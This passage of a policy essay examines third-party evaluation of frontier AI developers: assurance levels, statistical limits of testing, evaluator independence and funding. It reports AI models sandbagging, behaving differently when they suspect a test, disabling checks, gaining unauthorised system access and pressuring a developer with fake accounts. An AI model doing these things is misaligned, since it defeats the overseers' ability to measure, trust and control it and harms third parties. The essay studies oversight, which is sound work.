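There is a reasonable case for some such rule, because employees can be mistaken or know only part of a story, and an evaluator who published every remark would soon publish something false. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use. OpenAI also pointed out that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, and said it expected to deepen these relationships over time.

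Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the partners are credible, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge of 12 September. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its promises under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz suspects that the company is retreating from that stronger promise, but hopes the pilots will lead to it.

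The charge is fair as a description of the current terms, since Transluce itself rejects the label "employee-like". It will be easier to judge in 2027 whether OpenAI has abandoned the pledge. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a fuller assessment early that year, with "broader and deeper embedded access", but they have not settled the details.

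## How much can an outside evaluation establish?

Deeper access lets evaluators see more of a company, but readers also need to know how far to trust the conclusions. Evaluators could report that they found no problem after three weeks of questioning a model or after a year of searching the company's records. Even a long evaluation can't cover every situation, and the model may behave differently while the evaluators are watching.

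### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes the audit, not the company, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. The table gives typical terms for each level and the January 2026 estimates of when each would become feasible. The dates for the top two levels depended on large investments beginning soon.

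| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the audit could still miss | Feasible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of a model, its raw reasoning, and the option to switch filters off; a few internal documents and interviews | Abilities that are hard to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already |
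| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of training logs; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; interviews across several teams | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 (high) | Years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
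| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Completely new ways of evading the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

The levels differ most in how much auditors take on trust. At AAL-1, they accept the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, they rerun a sample of the company's own tests, compare its policies with records of real decisions, and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. They still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. AAL-3 auditors verify every important part of the safety argument, and someone other than the company pays them. AAL-4 auditors assume that the company is rich, determined, and trying to cheat. The paper compares this level to arms control and suggests that the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance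 with an AI safety agreement.

For now, Brundage and colleagues think frontier developers in general should start with AAL-1 audits and the most advanced should soon move up to AAL-2. They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Anthropic and Accenture are each expected to put $1 billion into embedded evaluation, so lack of money probably isn't what keeps leading companies from AAL-2.

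### Where recent assessments fall

Nobody officially grades assessments on this scale, and the paper came out before the main assessments of 2026, so placing them on it requires interpretation. The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025 fall just short of AAL-1. Each company had API access to the other's models, with some safeguards relaxed, but did not examine how the other made its decisions.

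METR's Frontier Risk Report fits AAL-1 for Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR looked at each company as a whole, which is more than AAL-1 requires, but it spent only a month on the assessment and relied partly on what the companies told it. At Anthropic, David Rein's attacks on the monitoring system added the kind of direct evidence that AAL-2 calls for, though only about one set of safeguards.

METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2, because of its length and METR's access to internal data and staff. But METR couldn't use the unreleased models, and the assessment was about the pace of AI research, so readers learn almost nothing from it about matters such as how well Anthropic protects its model weights. None of these assessments approaches AAL-3, because the companies could refuse requests.

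### Why auditors look beyond the model

A finding can be right about a model and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen, all of them possible at Larkspur, the fictional company.

Auditors might approve Larkspur's public chatbot while its engineers use a stronger model with wider permissions. They might test the chatbot in May, and Larkspur might then relax a filter or connect the model to customers' email in June. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a single conversation may still help with it when software splits the request into many steps. Finally, Larkspur might fail to secure its model weights even if it guards its public service carefully.

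For these reasons, the paper recommends that auditors study computing hardware and decision-making as well as models. It also recommends that each finding list the assumptions behind it and expire when one of them stops being true.

Auditors with full access still have to know which records to search. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking tests. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that it should have included. In August, staff gathering material for METR noticed the missing transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude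 review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

An outside auditor who had carefully rechecked the original 141,000 transcripts would have confirmed the wrong total. METR did not find the incident, but its involvement helped because Anthropic had to assemble its records for someone else.

### What ten thousand clean tests show

Testing has a statistical limit even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose that Larkspur 3 fails in an unknown fraction *p* of its uses, and an evaluator runs *n* independent tests that resemble real use. The chance that all of them come back clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

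(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

When *p* is small, the solution is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the evaluator can rule out failure rates above roughly 3 in 10,000. If people use the model 10 million times a day, there could still be up to 3,000 failures a day. The true number could be zero, but the evaluator can't establish that from these tests. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the evaluator would need 30 million tests without a failure.

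That calculation is optimistic because it assumes the tests are independent. An evaluator might write 100 scenarios and reword each one 100 times. If the model's behaviour depends almost entirely on the scenario, those 10,000 tests provide little more information than 100 would. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises to about 3%, or up to 300,000 failures a day.

The calculation fails if the tests leave out part of real use. Suppose 1% of uses involve a situation that the tests don't include, such as a long task in an unusual language, and the model fails in a tenth of those uses. The model would then fail 10,000 times a day, more than three times the supposed upper bound, and running the same tests a million more times would not reveal any of these failures.

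Attackers are a further problem because they search for failures rather than coming across them by chance. If only one phrasing in a million gets past the safeguards, an ordinary user will almost never type it, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly and share it with others.

### When the model suspects a test

Evaluators can try to make their tests resemble real use, but models often detect the difference. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 for misaligned behaviour. In 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

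A model can suspect that it is being tested and still do what it would have done anyway, so this doesn't mean that it behaved differently in 96% of cases. Anthropic tried to measure the more worrying situation, in which the suspicion affects a decision. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal states to review transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits, and a judge then scored them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the score was high enough to connect the awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers don't know how far to discount the other results.

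A small experiment suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards. It took a shortcut in 34% of attempts, but when peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but a drop like that could easily make a model look more honest than it is.

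Tests can also make models look worse. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI studied long tasks in which agents ran into warnings, restrictions or other obstacles. All six models did worse in the evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving them in opposite directions. The gap between evaluation and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the evaluation's purpose. For instance, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in real use. Hsu and Arnesen's finding may also help explain peralice's, since the added line hinted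 at what the benchmark was for.

Sometimes a model treats real people as part of the test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think nothing is real.

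Good behaviour is harder to interpret. AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. Either training has improved or the newer models are better at recognising tests. More tests of the same kind won't settle this, because both explanations predict good scores.

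Reading a model's written reasoning helps only when the model writes down its suspicions. Anthropic said in June that Mythos 5 did not always do so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as one limitation of its safety case that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. The problem may be growing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's 96% result, found that many properties that let people monitor AI agents were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

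### When a test misses what a model can do

Tests of ability have a different weakness, because a model that fails a task may be unable to do it, or the evaluator may not have found the right way to ask. Getting a model to show what it can do is called elicitation, and it can involve better instructions, more time to reason, better tools or extra training.

The number of attempts alone can greatly change the result. Suppose Larkspur 3 writes a working attack program in 5% of attempts. An evaluator who allows one attempt per task will correctly report a 5% success rate, but that figure understates the danger from an attacker who can try 50 times and check each result. If the attempts are independent, that attacker will succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

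Evaluators can also overestimate a model's ability by adjusting its instructions to suit the same questions that produce the final score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of government institutes), calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80% of the questions for tuning and keeping the rest unseen until the final run. Models may also score well by finding the answers online or disabling the checks that would catch a failure.

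An evaluator with three weeks and API access will probably miss abilities that take months of work to bring out. A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's o3 did this in the 2025 cross-testing exercise and wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so. Not every model's written reasoning will reveal sandbagging, so AAL-2 auditors would use access to a model's internals to look for signs of it.

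### Attempts to agree on good practice

Several groups have tried to make evaluations more consistent. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how its member companies use outside assessors. In July 2026, the International Network published a guide for evaluators, backed by institutes from nine countries and the European Union. OpenAI published a playbook in May 2026, though a single developer's playbook carries less weight as a common standard. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard covers the conditions under which evaluators work.

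The Forum and the network both want evaluators to ask whether a test measures the danger it is supposed to measure. The Forum gives the example of a pathogen test, which may show only that a model knows general microbiology, not that it could help make a weapon. Both also want evaluators to understand the subject they are testing and to keep records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the work.

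The International Network advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, keep complete logs, report the uncertainty in their results, and compare AI graders with human judgement on a sample of answers. It also advises them to report when a model's output mentions that it may be in a test. But the network warns that a model may have recognised a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this is an open research problem.

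The Frontier Model Forum covers more kinds of assessment but asks for less. Outsiders can check a developer's work, test a model with their own methods or supply expertise the developer lacks, but the developer decides when and how deeply to involve them. The Forum calls these practices rather than standards, and acknowledges that results from different assessors are hard to compare without technical standards.

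The network's guide mainly covers automated tests of what models can do. It leaves out attempts to break safeguards, tests of how models tend to behave, and most of the problems specific to testing agents, which are the areas where recent incidents have caused the most concern. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will pay particular attention to agents in its next round of guidance. The guide also leaves open what evaluators should prioritise when they can't do everything. France's evaluation institute has suggested that they first work out what decision the test will inform and which results would change that decision.

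### No agreed pass mark

Developers often don't publish what result would change their decision. In one of Anthropic's biology exercises, graders estimated that the work participants did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Opus 5.5. No submission scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's second biological threshold. Mowshowitz (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026) agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. Without an answer, an outsider could repeat the exercise perfectly and still not know whether the model had reached the threshold.

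Neither the Forum's report nor the network's guide sets a pass mark, and the guide explicitly excludes the interpretation of results. Better measurement alone can't determine what the pass mark should be. Whether a possible 3,000 failures a day is acceptable depends on whether a failure means a spoiled recipe or usable weapon instructions, and on how much risk people will accept in return for the model's benefits.

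## Can evaluators stay independent of the companies that admit them?

Without an agreed pass mark, a lot depends on the evaluator's judgement, and evaluators often need something from the company they are judging. The company may pay them, control what they see, employ their friends or have grounds to sue them. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting how AI audits were done, notes that researchers have long valued conflict-of-interest disclosures but that auditors' independence remains a concern in AI.

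These pressures can bias a finding even if no one lies. An evaluator might choose a slightly easier test or accept an explanation they should have questioned further.

### Who pays the evaluator

Suppose Larkspur, the fictional company, pays an evaluator $500,000 per assessment, and the evaluator hopes to do five more. The evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance of losing Larkspur's business after a gentle report and a 50% chance after a harsh one. Compared with a gentle report, a harsh one therefore has an expected cost of 40% of the $2.5 million in future fees, or $1 million, which is twice the fee for the current assessment. This is true even though the contract states that the fee doesn't depend on the results.

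Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market rate, as clients do in established industries. Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the outcome, and it takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. These rules prevent a company from buying a result or funding Apollo in other ways, but Apollo still has a reason to want the next contract. SecureBio asks some for-profit firms to cover the cost of an assessment, takes no money for other assessments, and discloses in its public reports whether it was paid.

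Accenture has much more at stake, because it also develops AI products with Anthropic, the company it evaluates. In accounting, the standard warning about mixing these roles is Enron. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that the auditor Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and looked the other way when signs of fraud appeared. Congress responded in 2002 by barring auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. That law covers financial audits, so it doesn't stop Accenture from evaluating a business partner. (Accenture began as Andersen's consulting arm, but it had broken away before Enron collapsed and had no part in the scandal.)

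METR takes no money from AI companies. Its donors include the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, along with large foundations and wealthy individuals, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. On 14 August 2026, METR reported in its *Updates* that it had received about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. That is a lot for a nonprofit of its size, so METR could lose a company's goodwill without having to close.

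METR has also tightened its rules on donations. In an undated fundraising post, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from AI companies' employees if the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half its funding. METR now cannot accept donations made by or at the direction of anyone employed at a frontier company. The stricter rule makes sense because much of an AI employee's wealth may be in company shares, so their donation can be indirect funding from the company. It also means refusing donations from some of the people who know most about the risks.

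METR still accepts free use of the companies' models, which Barnes listed as one of its conflicting incentives. AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage leads, has a similar rule, accepting computing credits from developers but not cash. Credits for a public model are worth about as much as the cash needed to buy the same use, and a well-funded evaluator could pay for some of that use itself. But no donor can replace access to an unreleased model, because only its developer can provide it.

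| Organisation | What it takes from developers | Main pressure that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Free use of models, no money | Needs companies to let it in; needs donors |
| AVERI | Computing credits, no cash | Promotes auditing, so gains if audits spread, but doesn't conduct them |
| SecureBio | Costs of some assessments | Repeat work |
| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees | Repeat work |
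| Accenture | A large evaluation partnership and a joint products business | Could lose both if relations sour |

Donors can also bias an evaluator. People who give money to prevent AI catastrophes may give more when the news is alarming, so a donor-funded group could have a reason to exaggerate. METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the risk from particular models was low, which is some evidence that it doesn't exaggerate risks to attract donations.

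### What happened when factories stopped paying their auditors

The best evidence that auditors' pay affects their findings comes from Indian factories. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) report a two-year randomised trial they ran with Gujarat's environmental regulator. The state required certain polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

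The trial covered 473 plants. The researchers left about half of them under the old system and changed four things for the others:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Independent engineers revisited a random sample of plants soon afterwards and took the same readings again.
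- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors' reports were often false. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, or fine dust, but the engineers' readings showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a standard. Some firms audited plants in both groups and reported more truthfully when the plant wasn't paying them, so the difference did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

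The plants' average emissions then fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the large differences between plants. Most of the drop came from the worst polluters, who had the most reason to fear the regulator once it had accurate readings.

The researchers made most of the changes at once, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment and central payment removed the auditors' reason to please the plant, and repeat measurements put dishonest auditors at risk of being caught. Copying only the payment scheme can't be expected to produce the full 80%.

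The finding about who chooses and pays the auditor carries over best to AI. Larkspur's evaluator faces the same temptation as an auditor in Gujarat, and a central pool would remove it in the same way. Repeat measurements could work for some AI tests. A second team could rerun a random sample of an evaluator's tests on the same version of a model, if the company kept that version available.

Other parts of the trial don't transfer as well. It would be hard to pay AI auditors a bonus for accuracy, because two honest teams can disagree about whether a model has a dangerous ability, and neither has a true answer to check against. With dust from a chimney, an engineer can repeat the measurement and compare the result with a legal limit. Random assignment also needs a good supply of qualified auditors, and few people specialise in evaluating frontier AI.

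The biggest difference is that plants in Gujarat had to accept an auditor, and the regulator could punish them for what the auditor found. An AI company can usually decline an evaluation if it doesn't like the evaluator it is assigned. Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because a regulator with power over the plants read them, whereas the Belfer Center researchers found that governments had taken almost no binding action on findings about AI. Paying evaluators differently would probably make their reports more accurate, but the trial gives less reason to expect companies to respond to those reports.

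### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to pay into a common fund, which would then choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The leading companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion in 2025, so each would have contributed about $10 million to $50 million. The contribution would grow with the company's investment, and a company couldn't cut it to punish an unwelcome report.

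One large company's contribution might pay for several dozen audits at the second assurance level defined by Brundage and colleagues, based on their rough cost estimates.

An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with input from industry and civil society, partly to reduce the antitrust problems that can arise when competitors pool money. The fund would set minimum requirements for assessors, such as experience trying to break AI systems and good security of their own. It would also rotate assessors after a set period, much as listed British companies have to change their auditors. A protected channel would let people report interference, and companies that retaliate would face penalties. In the longer run, Koivula and Tlaie want recognised bodies to accredit assessors.

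The proposal has a problem from the start because it relies on the developers' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, to bring together the first members and provide the first money. The Forum has some relevant experience, since an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, initially ran its AI Safety Fund. But companies that join a fund voluntarily can also leave it, and the fund's managers, knowing this, might avoid choosing the assessor whom the largest contributor disliked most.

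Rotating evaluators has drawbacks too. METR's staff learned a lot about Anthropic's monitoring by spending weeks attacking it, and a new team would have to learn much of that from scratch. Because only a handful of groups are qualified, a company might also run out of new ones in a few years.

Even with a well-run fund, companies would still control what assessors see. Koivula and Tlaie ask that assessors get "sufficient access", which funding can't guarantee.

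### Needing to be let in

Even a well-funded evaluator has to consider whether a company will invite it back. METR, which takes no fees from the companies, admitted that its relationships with them had influenced its Frontier Risk Report. A company can also bias a finding more directly by sharing only the records that make it look good.

That concern came up after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the company brought in METR and Redwood Research to examine the incident. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter to OpenAI saying that new reporting and research suggested the company "may have limited an independent audit" and that the operation was broader than it had acknowledged. This is an allegation, and METR did publish a detailed report. But an evaluator that relies on records from the company can describe only what those records cover, and may not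 know how much is missing.

Companies have a legitimate reason to restrict access because evaluators can be hacked. METR disclosed in August that it had two notable security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the other, attackers systematically probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes that no sensitive information was reached in either incident.

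METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed". The levels cover information about METR's funding and its relationships with AI companies, as well as secret data. This system makes leaks less likely, but probably also means fewer people at METR can challenge a conclusion that rests on the most sensitive evidence.

The most practical way for evaluators to protect their independence is to announce their work when it starts and report what access they were refused. Using several evaluators at each company would also help, since a company that shuts out one critic would still face scrutiny from the others.

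### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1 is the AI Evaluator Forum's attempt to turn such protections into minimum conditions for outside evaluations. SecureBio, which helped develop the standard and has adopted it, explains how it applies each condition to its own work on biological risks:

1. **Enough access.** SecureBio tests versions of a model as close as possible to the one that customers will use. It also requests versions without safety filters or safety training, to see what the model could do if someone got around them. If it thinks its access was inadequate, its public report has to say so.
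2. **Few conflicts of interest.** Funding can't depend on results, and no developer can control the work through its money or its position. Reports disclose any funding and other possible conflicts.
3. **Control of the analysis.** SecureBio chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. The developer sees the report before publication and can point out confidential business information.
4. **Open methods and results.** Readers learn which tests SecureBio ran, with which tools and settings, which versions it had and for how long.
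5. **Limited redactions.** SecureBio withholds dangerous biological information and protected intellectual property. Developers have no authority to remove unfavourable results, and the report indicates whether redactions materially affect the conclusions.

These conditions work well against open interference but less well against an evaluator's wish to be invited back, because an evaluator can disclose every fee and still soften its wording. The standard also can't make a developer agree to anything. SecureBio "requests" a model without safety filters, and if the developer refuses, the main remedy is to tell readers about the refusal.

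The condition on redactions is stricter than some agreements that evaluators have signed, including METR's for its autumn assessment of Anthropic.

SecureBio has added rules of its own. It keeps some test questions entirely private and compares models' scores on these with their scores on questions it has shared. A model that does much better on the shared ones may have seen them in training. When SecureBio runs private tests for a developer, it reports only summary scores, so the company can't tune the model to particular questions. When the results are suitable for the public, it also publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's so that its findings aren't taken out of context.

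Support for AEF-1 comes mainly from the organisations it governs. METR contributed to it, according to METR's *Careers* page. People from METR, SecureBio, Transluce, AVERI and the research organisation RAND were due to speak at the AI Evaluator Forum launch event, although speaking there doesn't mean adopting the standard. Evaluators gain bargaining power if they all insist on the same terms, because a company then can't hire whoever asks for least. They lose that power if a large commercial firm is willing to work without those terms.

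### Former colleagues and effective altruism

AI safety is a small field in which many people have worked together, and some are friends or married. An evaluator may find it harder to criticise a former colleague's work, or may hope to be hired by the company later. Koivula and Tlaie also point out that people who leave AI companies often can't sell their shares for some time, so an evaluator who used to work at one might profit if it does well.

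Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from taking part in its evaluation. This is a sensible rule, though a small group could lose its best expert for a particular job. Friendships with company staff are harder to regulate. METR commits to reducing conflicts of interest where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports.

Evaluators can't easily avoid hiring from AI companies, because few other people know how the companies train their models. Barnes wrote that METR had to compete with the companies for staff, and that the companies' rapidly rising pay made recruiting harder. METR advertises base salaries competitive with those at the top AI companies, which makes its staff less tempted to leave for one of them.

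These ties became a political issue in September 2026, after the Hugging Face investigation. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and some AI executives saw the existing evaluators as too close to the leading AI companies. Critics also attacked people at METR and elsewhere for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money and effort into preventing AI catastrophes.

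Critics pointed out that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. They also noted that an Anthropic employee had just left to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials added that the research community has always been close-knit and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models.

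METR's reply about the dates is relevant, because a board seat can't influence an investigator before anyone has considered it. But such appointments usually take time to arrange, so a strict conflict rule would also require the date when discussions began. The reply about expertise explains why such ties are common, but they can still cause harm. Disclosing them in the report would be better than leaving journalists to find them.

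The complaint about effective altruism suggests the opposite bias. Someone close to OpenAI might go easy on it, while someone committed to a movement that fears AI might exaggerate the danger. Barnes published the fundraising post on the movement's main online forum, and two of METR's funders, Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, have roots in the movement. These ties are a reason to check METR's work for bias, but they don't show that it is biased. In the same review, METR criticised Anthropic's evidence and accepted its conclusions, which fits neither accusation very well.

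Replacing these evaluators would mostly exchange one set of interests for another. Curi mentions Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor that already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complains that many evaluations measure only performance and ignore, for example, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. His criticism is fair. A contractor like Booz Allen would have fewer ties to effective altruism, but it would also need to keep its customers. One former adviser to President Trump suggested the programmer John Carmack as an evaluator. A single respected outsider might be very independent but unable to check several companies at once.

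### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact there.

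OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). A week later, the three published a letter about their dismissal, and OpenAI responded that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company alleged a pattern of misconduct but didn't disclose what they had done or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

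The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI gave "the way I communicated with METR" as the reason for the firing, and did so only verbally (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak said. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter says Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

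Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that Wang had accessed an executive's email. According to Wang, OpenAI had granted that access for recruiting, and the IT department never acted on a request to remove it. The letter also denies that the three leaked concerns to The Information about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. The publication had run an article on the subject in September.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI says it investigated thoroughly, but it hasn't published the results, though an employer may have good reasons not to publish details about individuals. Korbak's account is first-hand but describes a private conversation. Wang's case seems to have little to do with METR, which makes it less likely that contact with evaluators explains all three dismissals. But OpenAI has not publicly denied Korbak's claim about what the company said in that meeting.

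The dismissals could make evaluations worse even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. An engineer who sees a security guard escort METR's main contact out, and doesn't know which rule the contact broke, may decide to tell METR as little as possible. According to the letter, current employees were already afraid to speak up. OpenAI could reduce this problem by giving staff written rules on what they may share with each evaluator and telling anyone it dismisses, in writing, which rule they broke.

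The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside evaluators much less access. OpenAI did not end the work, and METR joined OpenAI's embedded assessment programme in November. The fear about access was closer to being right, because the programme limits talking to staff, though no public evidence connects those limits to the dismissals.

### Legal protection for testers

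Outsiders who test a public model without asking permission avoid most of these problems because they have no fee or invitation to lose. Their independence can be valuable. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, warned at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". But independent testers have the least legal protection.

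Safety testers have to try to get around a model's safeguards, but a company's terms of service usually forbid this. The company can close a tester's account or, in principle, sue. A cautious researcher may therefore skip the riskiest tests, even though these penalties would not deter an attacker. The published results will then make the model look safer than it is.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) ask AI companies to promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find, and not to suspend their accounts for the testing. The promise about accounts may matter more from day to day, because a company can close an account within minutes and a researcher without one can't finish the work. They argue that companies' own researcher access programmes are a poor substitute for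 these promises, partly because the company decides who gets in.

A company that makes such a promise needs a way to tell researchers from attackers posing as researchers. Independent reviewers could approve researchers in advance, or the company could judge testers afterwards by whether they reported the flaw privately and avoided harming anyone. Advance approval is safer for the tester, but it again gives someone the power to turn researchers away, so it matters that the company doesn't choose the reviewers.

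US law gives independent evaluators only partial protection. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. This policy doesn't stop a company from suing. It was also written for people looking for security flaws, so it may not cover someone testing whether a chatbot deceives its users.

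Evaluators with a contract have permission to test, but they have also promised confidentiality, and publishing a finding could break that promise. The open letter on embedded evaluators asks companies not to sue over unflattering conclusions. Such a clause is useful only if it specifies what the evaluator may publish, because a company that dislikes a conclusion can still sue over the confidential details that support it.

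## Which developers and models escape outside checks?

Standards such as AEF-1 can only help at companies that work with outside evaluators, and most developers work with them much less than Anthropic and OpenAI do. The table shows what was publicly known about twelve developers in early December 2026. It draws on METR's list of frameworks and record of its own work, and on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) is the source for agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

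"No public evidence" means only that the table's sources mention no such arrangements. The company may have private arrangements, or public ones not covered in these sources, so the phrase does not imply that the company refused outside checks.

| Developer | Published framework | Outside testing before release | Part in METR's early 2026 assessment | Embedded evaluators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
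| Anthropic | Yes | METR tested Claude Opus 5.5; Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5.2 | Yes | METR, Accenture |
| OpenAI | Yes | METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | Limited pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Agreement with CAISI | Yes | No public evidence |
| Meta | Yes | METR tested internal models in early 2026 | Yes | No public evidence |
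| Microsoft | Yes | Agreement with CAISI | Not named | No public evidence |
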